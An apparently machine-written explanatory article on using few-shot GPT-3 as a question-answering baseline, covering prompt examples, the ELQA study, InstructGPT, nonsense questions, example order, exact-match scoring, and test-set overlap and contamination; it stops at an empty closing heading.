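# Few-shot GPT-3 as a question-answering baseline, and what comparison with human answer ratings can show

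## GPT-3, prompts with examples, and human ratings of answers

Between 2020 and 2023, researchers commonly used GPT-3 as a baseline for automatic question answering. GPT-3 is a language model, a program that continues a piece of text, which OpenAI introduced in 2020. Researchers gave it a few questions with answers, added a new question, and took the text it produced next as its answer. They often compared that answer with ones people had posted on public question sites.

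An answer can look as good as a person's and still not be safe to rely on. In *ELQA*, Behzad, Schneider and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-3 on questions about English grammar and usage. They thought many of its answers would have earned high ratings from the site's users, but they would not trust those answers without human review.

### What GPT-3 was

OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict the next token in a text from the tokens before it. A token is a short word or a fragment of a longer one. Training adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, which are the internal numbers that turn input into output, until its predictions improve. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*). A model that has had only this training is called a base model.

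GPT-3 could process 2,048 tokens at a time, very roughly 1,500 English words. That limit covered any instructions and examples, the question and the answer. The model had no documents or search engine to consult, so it answered from information stored in its weights during training. This is called closed-book question answering.

A model trained on a large part of the web may have seen the test questions or their answers during training. This problem, called contamination, is an obvious concern when the questions come from a public website. Brown and colleagues looked for it in their own tests and concluded that it made little difference on most datasets but could have inflated the scores on a few.

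### With examples and without

Brown and colleagues defined the four usual ways to get a language model to do a particular task according to how much task-specific data each needs.

Fine-tuning needs the most examples of the task, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands. The researcher continues training the model on these examples, which changes its weights. This tends to give strong benchmark scores, but it requires a new dataset for every task. The model may also learn accidental regularities in that dataset, which can make a comparison with human performance unfair.

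In the few-shot setting, the model's weights don't change. The researcher writes several worked examples into the prompt (the text given to the model), adds a new question without its answer, and has the model supply the answer. Each question-and-answer pair is called an in-context example. Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100 examples, as many as would fit in the model's context window. Questions and answers from a web forum are longer, and Behzad and colleagues used four.

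A one-shot prompt gives a description of the task and one example, which is how people who hire workers online often explain a job. A zero-shot prompt gives only the description. That can be hard to follow even for a person, as in Brown and colleagues' example of a request for a table of world records for the 200-metre dash, which doesn't specify what the table should contain. They still thought that one-shot, and sometimes zero-shot, was the fairest comparison with people. This is less clear for question sites, where people have usually read many other answers before they write one, so giving the model a few examples doesn't seem like much of an unfair advantage.

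A baseline is a simple or standard system whose score researchers compare with those of other systems. Few-shot GPT-3 suited that role because researchers could use it for almost any task without training a model. Behzad and colleagues chose GPT-3 and T5, an older Google model, because both had already been strong baselines in other kinds of question answering.

### One name, several models

"GPT-3" may well refer to different models in a 2020 paper and a 2023 paper. The original is the base model, which OpenAI offered as davinci through its API (the interface outside developers use to send text to a model and get text back).

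A base model continues text, so it may continue a request instead of fulfilling it. Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave an example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). Given a request to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might continue with gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it predicts what would come next on some random webpage. Worked examples help for the same reason. When every earlier question on a page has an answer under it, the most likely text after the next question is an answer.

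*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI then trained GPT-3 further to do what users asked. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good responses, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these examples. The contractors next ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which output the contractors would prefer. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning to adjust the fine-tuned model towards outputs that the reward model scored highly. They called the result InstructGPT.

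Human judges chose its outputs over those of the base model 85% of the time. Against the base model with a few-shot prompt the figure was 71%, so a good prompt closed part of the gap and left most of it. (It was a good prompt: two of the researchers had spent an hour each competing to write it.)

InstructGPT models became the default on OpenAI's API in January 2022. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (OpenAI, 2022) suggests that the extra training mostly "unlocks" abilities the base model already had, since it used less than 2% of the computing power and data of the original training.

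The model text-davinci-003, which Behzad and colleagues call GPT-3, followed later in 2022. It is similar but not identical to the InstructGPT of the research paper, so the 85% and 71% do not carry over exactly. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* explains that OpenAI trained it against a reward model built from human comparisons, which tuned it towards text that people would score highly. The Decoder's *GPT-3.5* quotes Leike as saying that it did better on human preference "without being fundamentally more capable" than the model it was built on. OpenAI lists text-davinci-003 among its InstructGPT models, while Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models* puts it under GPT-3.5, apart from GPT-3.

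text-davinci-003 was trained to give answers that people rate highly, so a high rating from human judges partly reflects that training. The base model had no such training, so a high rating for it can't be explained this way. This kind of training also improved more than style. On tasks where the prompt already held all the needed information, Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for base GPT-3.

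### Whether anyone can still run them

According to OpenAI's list of retired models, *Deprecations*, the company shut down davinci and text-davinci-003 on 4 January 2024, along with the models customers had fine-tuned from davinci. Microsoft, which hosted its own copies, set 14 June 2024 as its retirement date for text-davinci-003.

OpenAI recommended davinci-002 as the replacement for davinci and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct as the replacement for text-davinci-003, but later scheduled both replacements to shut down on 28 September 2026. By mid-November 2026, none of OpenAI's upcoming retirements involved a model from the GPT-3 era. OpenAI says developers can sometimes arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown, but it doesn't say whether this applies to models it retired in 2024.

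OpenAI announced in *GPT-4 API general availability* that programs asking for "davinci" would switch automatically to davinci-002 on the shutdown date. A researcher who reran an old "davinci" script in the spring of 2024 would have got answers from the new model, and could easily have reported them as GPT-3's. Users of text-davinci-003 had to change the model's name by hand, so they would have known they were using a different model.

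Text-davinci-003 is no longer available through the standard API, so researchers can't ask it new questions or repeat old ones to check whether its answers are consistent. Anything the original researchers didn't test about its consistency will probably stay untested. New judges can still re-rate the answers that researchers kept, and Behzad and colleagues released their full human evaluation data.

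### How a question site ranks answers

Many of the human answers in these comparisons come from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites that includes two about English, one of them for learners. Anyone may answer a question, and users vote answers up or down. A posted answer is one that a person submitted this way, and its vote score is its upvotes minus its downvotes.

Voting on Stack Overflow is meant to move good content to the top and incorrect content to the bottom. According to the site's help text on voting, an upvote signals that a post is interesting, well-researched and useful, while a downvote signals that it contains wrong information, is poorly researched, or fails to communicate. The score doesn't record which of these reasons a voter had in mind.

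Stack Overflow has historically limited voting to users with enough reputation points, which they earn when others find their posts helpful. An upvote required 15 points and a downvote 125 (Stack Overflow, 2025), so far more people could upvote an answer than downvote it. In 2025 the site introduced "free votes" for newcomers who haven't yet reached the threshold.

The top answer on a page can also have a lower score than others below it. The asker can mark one answer as accepted, and for years the software pinned that answer above all others. In September 2021 Stack Overflow removed the pin and began sorting strictly by score. Other sites in the network could choose, and users of English Language & Usage, one of the two English sites, asked to keep the pin. In debating the change, some users argued that the asker is the least qualified person to pick the best answer. One replied that the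 asker at least has a reason to try the solution, while people who don't have the problem upvote whatever looks convincing.

### Votes, ratings and preferences

Researchers use three kinds of human verdict on answers, and the words for them slide into one another in the literature.

Voters are visitors to the site who choose to vote. They can see who wrote the answer, and the score has no fixed scale. In the larger version of the corpus that Behzad and colleagues collected, scores ran from −28 to 581, with an average of about 5. A score of 40 may reflect an excellent answer or a question that many people read.

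A rating is a score that a recruited judge gives to one answer on a stated criterion, using a fixed scale. For instance, a judge might rate the validity of an answer's information from 1 to 5. The researcher picks the judges, chooses the criteria, and can hide whether each answer came from a model or a person, which is called blinding.

In a preference comparison, a judge sees two answers to the same question and picks one. The preference rate is the share of comparisons that one source wins, so 50% means parity. The 85% and 71% for InstructGPT are preference rates. Ouyang and colleagues also collected ratings from 1 to 7, and they acknowledged weaknesses in both measures. Their judges had not written the prompts and could misread what the user wanted. The judges who helped produce the training data also agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if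 they chose between two answers at random.

Average ratings and head-to-head preferences can favor different sides on the same answers. Suppose a person and a model each answer ten questions, and a judge rates every answer from 1 to 5. The person gets a 4 each time. The model gets a 5 on seven questions and a 1 on the other three. The person's average is 4.0, slightly higher than the model's average of (7 × 5 + 3 × 1) / 10 = 3.8. But the model wins seven of the ten head-to-head comparisons, a preference rate of 70%. A reader can't tell from either figure alone that three of the model's answers got the lowest possible rating.

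In the ELQA study, Behzad and colleagues had six recruited judges rate answers without knowing their source. Their remark about "high user ratings" concerns a different measure, user votes, which those answers never received. The remark is a reasonable guess by people who had read many answers, but they did not test it.

### Fluency, correctness, usefulness and reliability

Each kind of verdict that researchers collect may reflect any of four qualities. One question from the ELQA study helps distinguish them. A user wanted to explain to a friend learning English why "to" is wrong in "I can't access to Gmail".

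An answer is fluent if it is well-formed and reads like a good answer, and correct if its content is true and answers the question. GPT-3's answer was fluent, with a description of the error, a correction and further examples. But it was incorrect, because the correction was "I can't access for Gmail". A judge who knows English well will notice this at once, but the friend might not, and the confident tone would not help her.

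An answer is useful if it helps the person who asked, and a correct answer may not. "Delete the 'to'" would have been correct, but it wouldn't have told the user which rule the friend was breaking, which was the question. Ouyang and colleagues found a clearer example when they tested InstructGPT on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often lead models to repeat common falsehoods. When the prompt told the model to reply "I have no comment" if unsure, it tended to give truthful but uninformative replies. They therefore counted truthful answers separately from answers that were both truthful and informative, and kept both counts separate from judges' preferences.

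Reliability is a property of the system, not of a single answer. It depends on how often and how predictably the system answers correctly across many questions and repeated tries, including the worst cases. The imaginary model above, with seven excellent answers and three terrible ones, would be a fine source if it flagged the terrible ones. Without flags, the reader has to check all ten. Behzad and colleagues wanted work on estimating confidence in each answer, so that learners would see only the best ones.

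## How example questions and answers drew answers from GPT-3

A few-shot prompt for question answering is a short document that breaks off just before an answer. Here is one with two examples, with slashes for line breaks:

> Q: How many legs does a spider have? / A: Eight. / Q: What is the capital of Peru? / A: Lima. / Q: Which planet is closest to the sun? / A:

The researcher sends this text to GPT-3 and reads what the model generates after the last "A:". The pattern makes another short answer, in this case "Mercury," the most likely continuation, even though the prompt contains no instruction to answer the question.

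### From prompt to answer

GPT-3 takes the text so far and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, write the probability of a whole answer as a product. For an answer of three tokens it is

p(y₁ | C, x) × p(y₂ | C, x, y₁) × p(y₃ | C, x, y₁, y₂)

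Here x is the new question, y₁ to y₃ are the tokens of the answer, and C is the context, all the example pairs joined together. C appears in every factor, so the examples affect every token of the answer.

A setting called temperature controls how the software picks each token. OpenAI describes it as a measure of how often the model outputs a less likely token, and recommends 0 for factual questions. At 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so if the resulting answer is wrong, the user will get the same wrong answer every time. At 1 it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so a token with a probability of 20% comes up about one time in five.

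After answering a question, a base model may well write another question and answer that too. Researchers therefore set a stop sequence, a string of characters that ends the output as soon as the model produces it. Liu and colleagues used a line break, which works when answers fit on one line. Forum answers often have several paragraphs, so they need a different marker.

The number of examples that fit in the prompt depends on their length. Liu and colleagues used 64 question-answer pairs for two sets of short factual questions, but only 10 for TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, because 64 of those exceeded the 2,048-token limit. Behzad and colleagues used only four because an average question and answer in the smaller ELQA corpus come to between 200 and 250 words and punctuation marks, not counting formatting code.

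If the possible answers are known in advance, a researcher can test the model without having it write anything, by comparing the probabilities it assigns to the options, such as "Positive" and "Negative" after a film review. Most experiments on prompts work this way because the results are easy to score, but they are less direct evidence about paragraph-long answers.

### What the examples convey

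The simplest thing examples convey is how long an answer should be. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on passages with the last word missing. Without examples the model has no way of knowing that the gap takes exactly one word, so it also gives probability to longer endings. Several fill-in-the-blank examples raised accuracy from 76% to 86%. (One example lowered it to 72.5%, perhaps because a single case isn't enough to reveal the pattern.)

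Examples can also affect how GPT-3 interprets a question. Liu and colleagues asked where the Dewey decimal system came from. With randomly chosen examples, GPT-3 answered "the library of Congress", as if the question were about a place. With examples about the origins of other things, such as the name Jack Russell, it correctly answered "Melvil Dewey".

GPT-3's answers also take on the tone of the examples and the beliefs expressed in them. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) tried several prompts on their 817 questions about popular falsehoods. With an ordinary trivia prompt, 20.4% of GPT-3's answers were true, compared with 12.5% when the prompt contained three example answers in the voice of a conspiracy theorist.

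The examples also indicate whether "I don't know" is an acceptable answer. This caused an early public argument about GPT-3.

### Nonsense questions

OpenAI gave early users a ready-made question-and-answer prompt. Kevin Lacker, a software engineer, used it unchanged in *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (2020). The prompt had five question-and-answer pairs, on American life expectancy, the president in 1955, his party, the president before George W. Bush, and the winner of the 1995 World Series. Each question had a definite answer, given in a complete, confident sentence.

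GPT-3 did well on ordinary trivia with this prompt. It also replied in complete, confident sentences to questions that have no answer. It answered that the sun has one eye, that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen, and that "You sporgle a morgle by using a sporgle." It named Queen Elizabeth I as the president of the United States in 1600.

Lacker concluded that GPT-3 wasn't quite able to reject a question or answer "I don't know." But he noted that the prompt contained no nonsense questions, and that a different prompt could change the model's behavior drastically.

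Arram Sabeti's *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* (2020) includes a reply from Nick Cammarata of OpenAI showing that GPT-3 could identify nonsense questions with a suitable prompt. Cammarata added an opening line to the prompt saying that the AI answers normal questions and replies "yo be real" to nonsense, along with two examples of nonsense questions getting that reply. According to Cammarata, GPT-3 continues the conversation as the AI in it would, so the prompt has to establish what that AI can't do.

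When Sabeti used the amended prompt to ask GPT-3 how many bonks are in a quoit, it replied "yo be real". He also looked at the token probabilities, which were 35.9% for "yo" and 17.5% for the next most likely token, "A", which led to "A quoit has two bonks." A user would never see the bad answer at temperature 0, but at temperature 1 the model would start on it about one time in six.

Sabeti then wrote a longer prompt and tried it on 51 questions. GPT-3 rejected 14 of 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones. The count of 29 is slightly generous because he changed the prompt partway through. GPT-3 had rejected "How does a computer hard drive work?", and he noticed that both examples beginning with "How" were nonsense. He added two sensible "How" examples, on changing a tire and on radios, and then counted the hard drive question as a success. Other accidental patterns in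 the examples remained. For instance, one nonsense example mentioned rainbows and Hawaii, and GPT-3 later rejected a sensible question about why Hawaii has so many rainbows.

GPT-3 could also accept a question and answer it incorrectly. It accepted all six questions about physical possibility but got four wrong, including one about whether a person can walk to Mars.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones rather than sense from nonsense. Davis (2022) tested a similar prompt that allowed three responses: the answer or "I don't know" for a meaningful question, and "yo be real" for nonsense. GPT-3 gave "yo be real" when he asked whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system, which is odd but has an answer. It gave "I don't know" when he asked whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address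 in the *Iliad*. When it gave an answer, it was right five times and wrong twice. Davis thought it did better than chance but was "certainly not reliable". He asked only about 25 questions, so I wouldn't put much weight on the exact rates, but his examples show that a prompt like Cammarata's can lead GPT-3 to reject a question that has an answer.

OpenAI later added a nonsense question to its stock question-answering prompt. In the version that Lin and colleagues used, the answer to a question about the square root of banana is "I have no comment." A commenter on *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, the post whose prompt Davis had adapted, noticed that the stock prompt now used "Unknown" for the same purpose. Two papers can therefore report GPT-3 results with OpenAI's question-answering prompt but differ on whether the examples allowed the model to decline.

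### How the ELQA researchers chose their examples

Behzad and colleagues wanted their four examples to cover different types of question. They randomly assembled five sets of four question-answer pairs, tried each set on some of their development questions (questions set aside for making such choices), and kept the set that scored best.

One of the scores was ROUGE-1, which measures how many single words a generated answer shares with a reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The five sets of examples scored 0.303, 0.296, 0.289, 0.286 and 0.273, so changing only the examples moved the score by as much as 0.030. On the test questions, the chosen prompt scored 0.312, and a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on 1,000 pairs scored 0.271. A worse set of examples might have removed most of that 0.041 lead.

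It's doubtful that the winning set gave the most accurate answers. GPT-3's wrong correction, "I can't access for Gmail", shares nearly all its words with the right one, so it would still score well on ROUGE-1. On BERTScore, which uses another language model to compare texts by meaning, the five sets scored almost the same, from 0.854 to 0.859, and the set with the worst ROUGE-1 came second. Behzad and colleagues didn't find the automatic scores very informative.

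This procedure is also "few-shot" only in a loose sense. The prompt held four answered questions, but choosing it took up to twenty, plus the development questions and their posted answers. Someone who had only four pairs and nothing to test them on could expect about the average score of the five sets, 0.289, rather than the best set's score. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) object to choosing prompts on a development set because it needs extra labeled data and so departs from the true few-shot setting. Lin and colleagues went further and ruled out tuning their baseline prompts on any of their questions.

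By that standard, the original GPT-3 results weren't strictly few-shot either. Brown and colleagues drew their examples at random, but where they had a development set, they used it to choose how many to include. The test questions stayed separate, so none of this is cheating, and picking the best of five is a mild form of selection. The term "few-shot" describes what is in the prompt, however much data went into choosing it.

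### Which examples, and in what order

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, measured how the choice and order of examples affected GPT-3's accuracy. They had it label film reviews as positive or negative, using ten sets of four examples, each in all 24 possible orders. Reordering the same four examples could move accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%.

People often quote those two numbers as if they described GPT-3 in general. They come from a much smaller version with 2.7 billion parameters. Lu and colleagues tested both sizes on the same film reviews. The small model averaged 78.0% with a standard deviation of 10.7 points, and the full model 93.9% with a standard deviation of 0.6. So on this task size nearly solved the problem. It didn't on a task of telling subjective sentences from objective ones, where the full model averaged 71.2% with a standard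 deviation of 7.3. (Because of the cost, they ran the full model on only two sets of examples in twelve orders each.)

How well an order of examples works for one model also doesn't predict how well it works for another. Lu and colleagues ranked the 24 orders by accuracy for each model, and the rankings for the small and full versions of GPT-3 had a correlation of only 0.05.

Zhao and colleagues traced the instability to three biases. The model tends to give answers that are frequent in the prompt, answers that appear near its end, and words that are common in the training data. When the prompt contained three positive reviews followed by one negative, the small GPT-3 labeled nearly 90% of new reviews negative. The bias toward frequent answers can make one example worse than none. On a task with 14 topics, average accuracy fell from 36.0% to 25.9% when they added a single example, because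 the model often repeated that example's topic.

The same thing happened with factual questions, which matters more here. Zhao and colleagues gave the small model four completed facts and had it complete another. It copied one of the four example answers in 50.2% of cases, though copying would have been correct in only 24.7%.

They measured the bias and divided it out. They replaced the review with "N/A", for which an unbiased model would give each label 50%, and in one case the model gave "Positive" 61.8%. Suppose a real review then gets 60% for "Positive" and 40% for "Negative". Dividing each by its "N/A" figure gives 0.60 / 0.618 = 0.97 and 0.40 / 0.382 = 1.05, so the corrected label is "Negative". This correction raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, but it is much harder to apply to a long answer, which has no short list of labels to correct.

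For each new question, Liu and colleagues searched a large training set for the most similar questions and used those as the examples. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, exact-match accuracy rose from 28.6% with random examples to 41.6% with similar ones. On TriviaQA the gain was smaller, from 59.2% to 62.4%, and one of their three methods of measuring similarity did slightly worse than random examples.

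The order of the similar examples made little difference in this test, where GPT-3 scored between 41.6% and 42.8% on Natural Questions across five orders. Which example comes last probably matters less when the prompt contains 64 relevant ones.

Some of the gain from using similar examples came from facts they contained. Asked which city Zeus was patron god of, GPT-3 answered "Olympia", matching the answer key, when one of the similar examples mentioned the statue of Zeus at Olympia. With random examples it answered "Athens". Choosing similar examples is a sensible way to build a useful system, but it weakens the claim that the model is answering from its weights alone. Copying doesn't fully explain the results, though, since reusing the answer to the most similar question scored only 24.0%.

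### Whether examples teach or remind

Researchers disagree about whether the model learns a new task from its examples or only uses them to recognize a task it already learned in training.

Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns a new task from the examples in its prompt or recognizes one it learned during training, and they thought the answer varied by task. GPT-3 must have learned to translate during training, so examples of translation can at most get it to use that ability. Using a made-up word after seeing its definition looks more like learning from the prompt.

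The best-known evidence that examples mainly remind a model of tasks it can already do comes from Min and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They kept the example inputs but replaced the correct labels with random ones, so a positive film review might be labeled "negative". Performance barely fell on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks, although it should have collapsed if the model were learning the task from the examples. Performance did depend on whether the examples showed the possible labels, the kind of text to expect, and the overall format. Even random English words as labels worked much better than no labels.

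This finding doesn't fully apply to open questions, which have no fixed set of labels. The content of example answers clearly has some effect on how GPT-3 answers them, as the conspiracy theorist's answers and the copied facts show. "Yo be real" is also hard to explain as a reminder alone. GPT-3 may already have been able to tell many nonsense questions from sensible ones, but it could only have learned from the prompt to answer the nonsense ones with that phrase.

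The reminding view seems mostly right for ELQA. Four example questions and answers about English can show GPT-3 what a good forum answer looks like, but they can't teach it the grammar needed for thousands of other questions. If GPT-3 explains a verb correctly, it almost certainly learned the relevant facts in training.

### Whether newer models still need examples

Models trained to follow instructions rely much less on examples. A user can now ask for a short answer, or ask the model to say when it is unsure. OpenAI currently advises developers to start with no examples, add a couple if that fails, and fine-tune only if neither works. It still recommends showing the model the exact output format.

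Reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before they answer, need different prompts. According to OpenAI's *Prompt engineering*, the company's other models benefit more than its reasoning models from explicit instructions about how to do a task. This is practical advice from the company that sells the models, and it doesn't include measurements of how much examples help.

When developers use examples, the results still depend on which ones they choose and how they order them. *Order Matters* (2025) compares the effect of choosing different examples with the effect of reordering them. It reports that good examples often give weak results in a poor order, and that it is hard to find an order that works well everywhere. All the prompts it compares contain examples, so it doesn't show whether a reasoning model of 2026 would answer questions more accurately with examples than without.

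### What a GPT-3 baseline measures

A GPT-3 baseline score reflects both the model and its prompt. Lin and colleagues got between 12.5% and 58.1% true answers from the same model by changing the prompt. The highest figure came from a prompt that told the model to decline to answer when unsure. Some baselines used no examples, including the one in TuringAdvice, a test of advice on people's real problems.

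This makes a baseline score a lower bound on what researchers could have got out of the model, since the best possible prompt does at least as well as the one they tried. Sabeti argued that one success proves GPT-3 can do something, but a failure doesn't prove it can't, because a slightly different prompt might work. Behzad and colleagues tried five sets of examples, though they had more than 21,000 training pairs to draw on. They might well have got better answers by choosing examples similar to each new question, as Liu and colleagues did, especially since many people ask about the same points of English.

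The bound holds only if the researchers didn't tune the prompt on the test questions and there are enough test questions that a good score isn't just luck. If the aim is to measure what the model learned in training, the examples also mustn't contain answers to the test questions.

The baseline is also a bound only on what a skilled researcher could get. An ordinary user who writes a worse prompt may get much worse answers than the baseline suggests. Sabeti could repair his prompt because he knew that the question about hard drives was sensible. A learner who asks why a sentence is wrong usually can't tell a good answer from a bad one, so she can't know that her prompt needs repair.

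## Tests with an answer key

The most direct way to check a model's answers is to ask questions with known answers and count how many it gets right. Brown and colleagues did this with GPT-3 in 2020, using three existing sets of short factual questions. TriviaQA comes from quiz websites. WebQuestions and Natural Questions contain queries that people typed into a search engine. Paid workers found the WebQuestions answers in the Freebase database and the Natural Questions answers in Wikipedia.

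### GPT-3 against fine-tuned models

Brown and colleagues compared GPT-3 with the best fine-tuned systems of the time. The figures are percentages of questions answered correctly.

| | TriviaQA | WebQuestions | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, no examples | 64.3 | 14.4 | 14.6 |
| GPT-3, one example | 68.0 | 25.3 | 23.0 |
| GPT-3, few examples | 71.2 | 41.5 | 29.9 |
| T5, fine-tuned | 50.1 | 37.4 | 34.5 |
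| T5, fine-tuned after extra training on facts | 60.5 | 44.7 | 36.6 |
| RAG, fine-tuned, with document search | 68.0 | 45.5 | 44.5 |

In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter T5 model on each dataset's training questions. The model then had to answer the test questions from memory. For the stronger version, they first trained the model to fill in names and dates missing from Wikipedia sentences. RAG could also search 21 million documents for each answer.

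On TriviaQA, GPT-3 beat both versions of T5 with no examples, and with a few examples it also beat RAG, which could look things up. It did less well on the search queries, scoring between the two versions of T5 on WebQuestions and below all three models on Natural Questions.

The 71.2% is not strictly comparable with the two scores above it. Brown and colleagues sent only the few-shot answers to TriviaQA's official test server and used the public development questions for the other two, so some of the final 3.2-point gain may come from the change of questions. The server has since closed, according to *LLaMA* (2023), Meta's paper on a family of models.

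### Why examples helped so unequally

A few examples nearly tripled GPT-3's score on WebQuestions and doubled it on Natural Questions, but added only about 7 points on TriviaQA. Brown and colleagues suggested that the search queries in the first two tests, or the style of their answers, were unlike the text GPT-3 had learned from, and that the examples let it adapt. They also thought Natural Questions might require finer details from Wikipedia than the model had stored.

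Differences between the answer keys are another possible explanation. *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2020) reports an average of 13.7 accepted answers per question in TriviaQA, 2.4 in WebQuestions and 1.2 in Natural Questions. A model that knows the answer but phrases it in an unexpected way will often still match one of 13 accepted forms, but rarely a single accepted form. Examples show the model which form the key expects, so they should help most where the key accepts the fewest answers. This can't fully explain the gains, since examples helped more on WebQuestions than on Natural Questions, even though WebQuestions accepts more answers per question.

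A later experiment shows that phrasing can greatly affect a model's score. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) tested text-davinci-003 on 301 questions sampled from Natural Questions. Scored against the key, the model got 12.6% right with no examples in the prompt and 33.9% with 64. When people judged the same answers, the scores were 71.4% and 75.8%. Examples added 21 points when answers were scored against the key but only 4 when people judged them, so most of the larger gain came from giving answers in a form the key would accept.

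This was the instruction-trained model, which tends to give long answers when it has no examples to copy, so the form of the answers may explain less of the base model's gain in 2020. But I'm still wary of taking the jump from 14.6% to 29.9% to mean that GPT-3 could correctly answer twice as many questions.

### How exact match goes wrong

All scores in the table use exact match. *LLaMA* describes the usual procedure. The software cuts the model's output at the first line break, final full stop or comma. It then converts the answer to lower case, strips articles, punctuation and extra spaces, and counts it as correct if the result is identical to any answer in the key. If the key contains only "Lima", then "lima." passes and "the city of Lima" fails.

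Tests with an answer key often count correct answers as wrong. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper on DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher, notes that Gopher "produces many correct answers that are not scored as such", even with examples in the prompt. When asked how long one cycle of the precession of Earth's axis takes, Gopher answered "25,700 years", but the key allowed "26,000 years" and "approximately 26,000 years".

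Roberts and colleagues checked 150 of T5's answers to Natural Questions that exact match had rejected. Only 93 (62%) were definitely wrong. Of the rest, 20 used different wording from the key, 20 were correct answers missing from the key, and 17 belonged to questions that nobody could answer without knowing when the user had asked them or which article they referred to. T5's accuracy rose from the mid-thirties to 57.8% when they excluded the unanswerable questions and corrected for the other scoring errors.

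The errors affect some systems more than others, so they can change which one looks best. When Kamalloo and colleagues scored answers by exact match, text-davinci-003 with examples ranked below all ten systems that searched documents. It came first when people judged the answers, though its lead of under three points is small for 301 questions. Systems that copy a phrase from Wikipedia have an advantage when workers also copied the answer key from Wikipedia.

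Exact match can also accept wrong answers, because the key itself may be wrong. For example, Natural Questions gives "K'iche'" as the largest ethnic group in Mexico, but the correct answer is "Mestizos". Exact match then gives credit to a model that repeats the error. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) also found factual errors in the keys they used for *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*. They kept those errors, so even their human judges gave credit for matching a false answer.

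Loosening the match creates other false positives. Wang and colleagues counted a long answer as correct if it contained an accepted answer anywhere, so "It was Quito, not Lima" would count as correct for a question about Peru's capital. The rule was still too strict overall, since GPT-4 scored 82.1% on TriviaQA by this method in April 2023 and 90.2% by human judgment.

Using a language model as the judge helps recognize correct answers that are worded differently from the answer key, but it also makes answers with invented details more likely to be accepted. When Kamalloo and colleagues used text-davinci-003 to grade its own zero-shot answers, it accepted 30 long answers that contained unsupported claims and that people had judged incorrect, while GPT-4 accepted nine.

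The corrected scores may be a little high. Roberts and colleagues rechecked only answers that exact match had rejected. Kamalloo and colleagues added newly accepted answers to the key and apparently removed none. Both procedures can raise a score but not lower it, so they reveal much more about the correct answers that exact match rejected than about the wrong answers it accepted.

### Repeated questions

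T5 had another advantage over GPT-3 because many of the test questions were barely new. Lewis and colleagues found that 28% to 34% of the questions in each test set had a paraphrase in the same dataset's training set. One such pair is two questions about who played the character Pink in *The Wall*, which differ only in how the film is named.

On Natural Questions, the stronger T5 correctly answered 77.2% of these repeated questions and 9.4% of questions whose answer appeared nowhere in the training set. Repeated questions make up 32.5% of the test, so they account for about 25 of T5's 36.6 points (0.325 × 77.2). GPT-3's prompt held at most a few dozen of the roughly 79,000 training questions, so T5's lead over GPT-3 is weak evidence that T5 knew more.

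Some fine-tuned models did little except repeat their training answers. *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* (2021) examines BART, a model smaller than GPT-3, on WebQuestions. Of BART's 609 correct answers, 604 also appeared among the training answers.

Repeated questions probably also helped GPT-3 when Liu and colleagues gave it training questions similar to the test question as examples. For up to a third of the Natural Questions test questions, the prompt could have contained the same question with its answer.

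Memorized training questions may not explain the whole gap between repeated and new questions. An appendix to *WebGPT* (2021), OpenAI's paper on a version of GPT-3 that could browse the web, includes a comparison with GPT-3 fine-tuned without the browser on just 256 TriviaQA questions. This model got 75.9% of the repeated questions right and 39.0% of those with no overlap in question or answer.

A model that has seen 256 questions can't have memorized tens of thousands of others from the same set, so the repeated questions must have been easier for some other reason. They may concern well-known facts, which would explain why quiz writers kept asking about them, or GPT-3 may have read them on the web during its original training. The breakdown can't distinguish between these explanations. It also doesn't describe the 71.2% result, since this model was fine-tuned and answered a different selection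 of TriviaQA questions.

### Contamination from the web

Brown and colleagues tried to remove test questions from GPT-3's training data, but a bug left some in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. So they built a "clean" version of each test by dropping any question that shared a run of about 13 words with the training data, or its whole text if it was shorter. If GPT-3 scored lower on the clean version, the overlap may have inflated its original score.

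Brown and colleagues did not single out any of the three question-answering sets for further investigation, which is fairly reassuring about verbatim copies. But their filter would miss reworded quiz questions, including many of the paraphrases that Lewis and colleagues found by hand. The clean questions might also be easier, which would hide an effect of memorization. Brown and colleagues acknowledged this possibility but thought it unlikely, because the scores on so many tests barely changed.

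The meaning of contamination is also less clear when a test measures factual knowledge. A model that learned the capital of Peru from an encyclopedia has the knowledge researchers want to measure. A model that memorized a quiz page will give the same answer, but may fail when a user words the question differently.

### A quiz with human players

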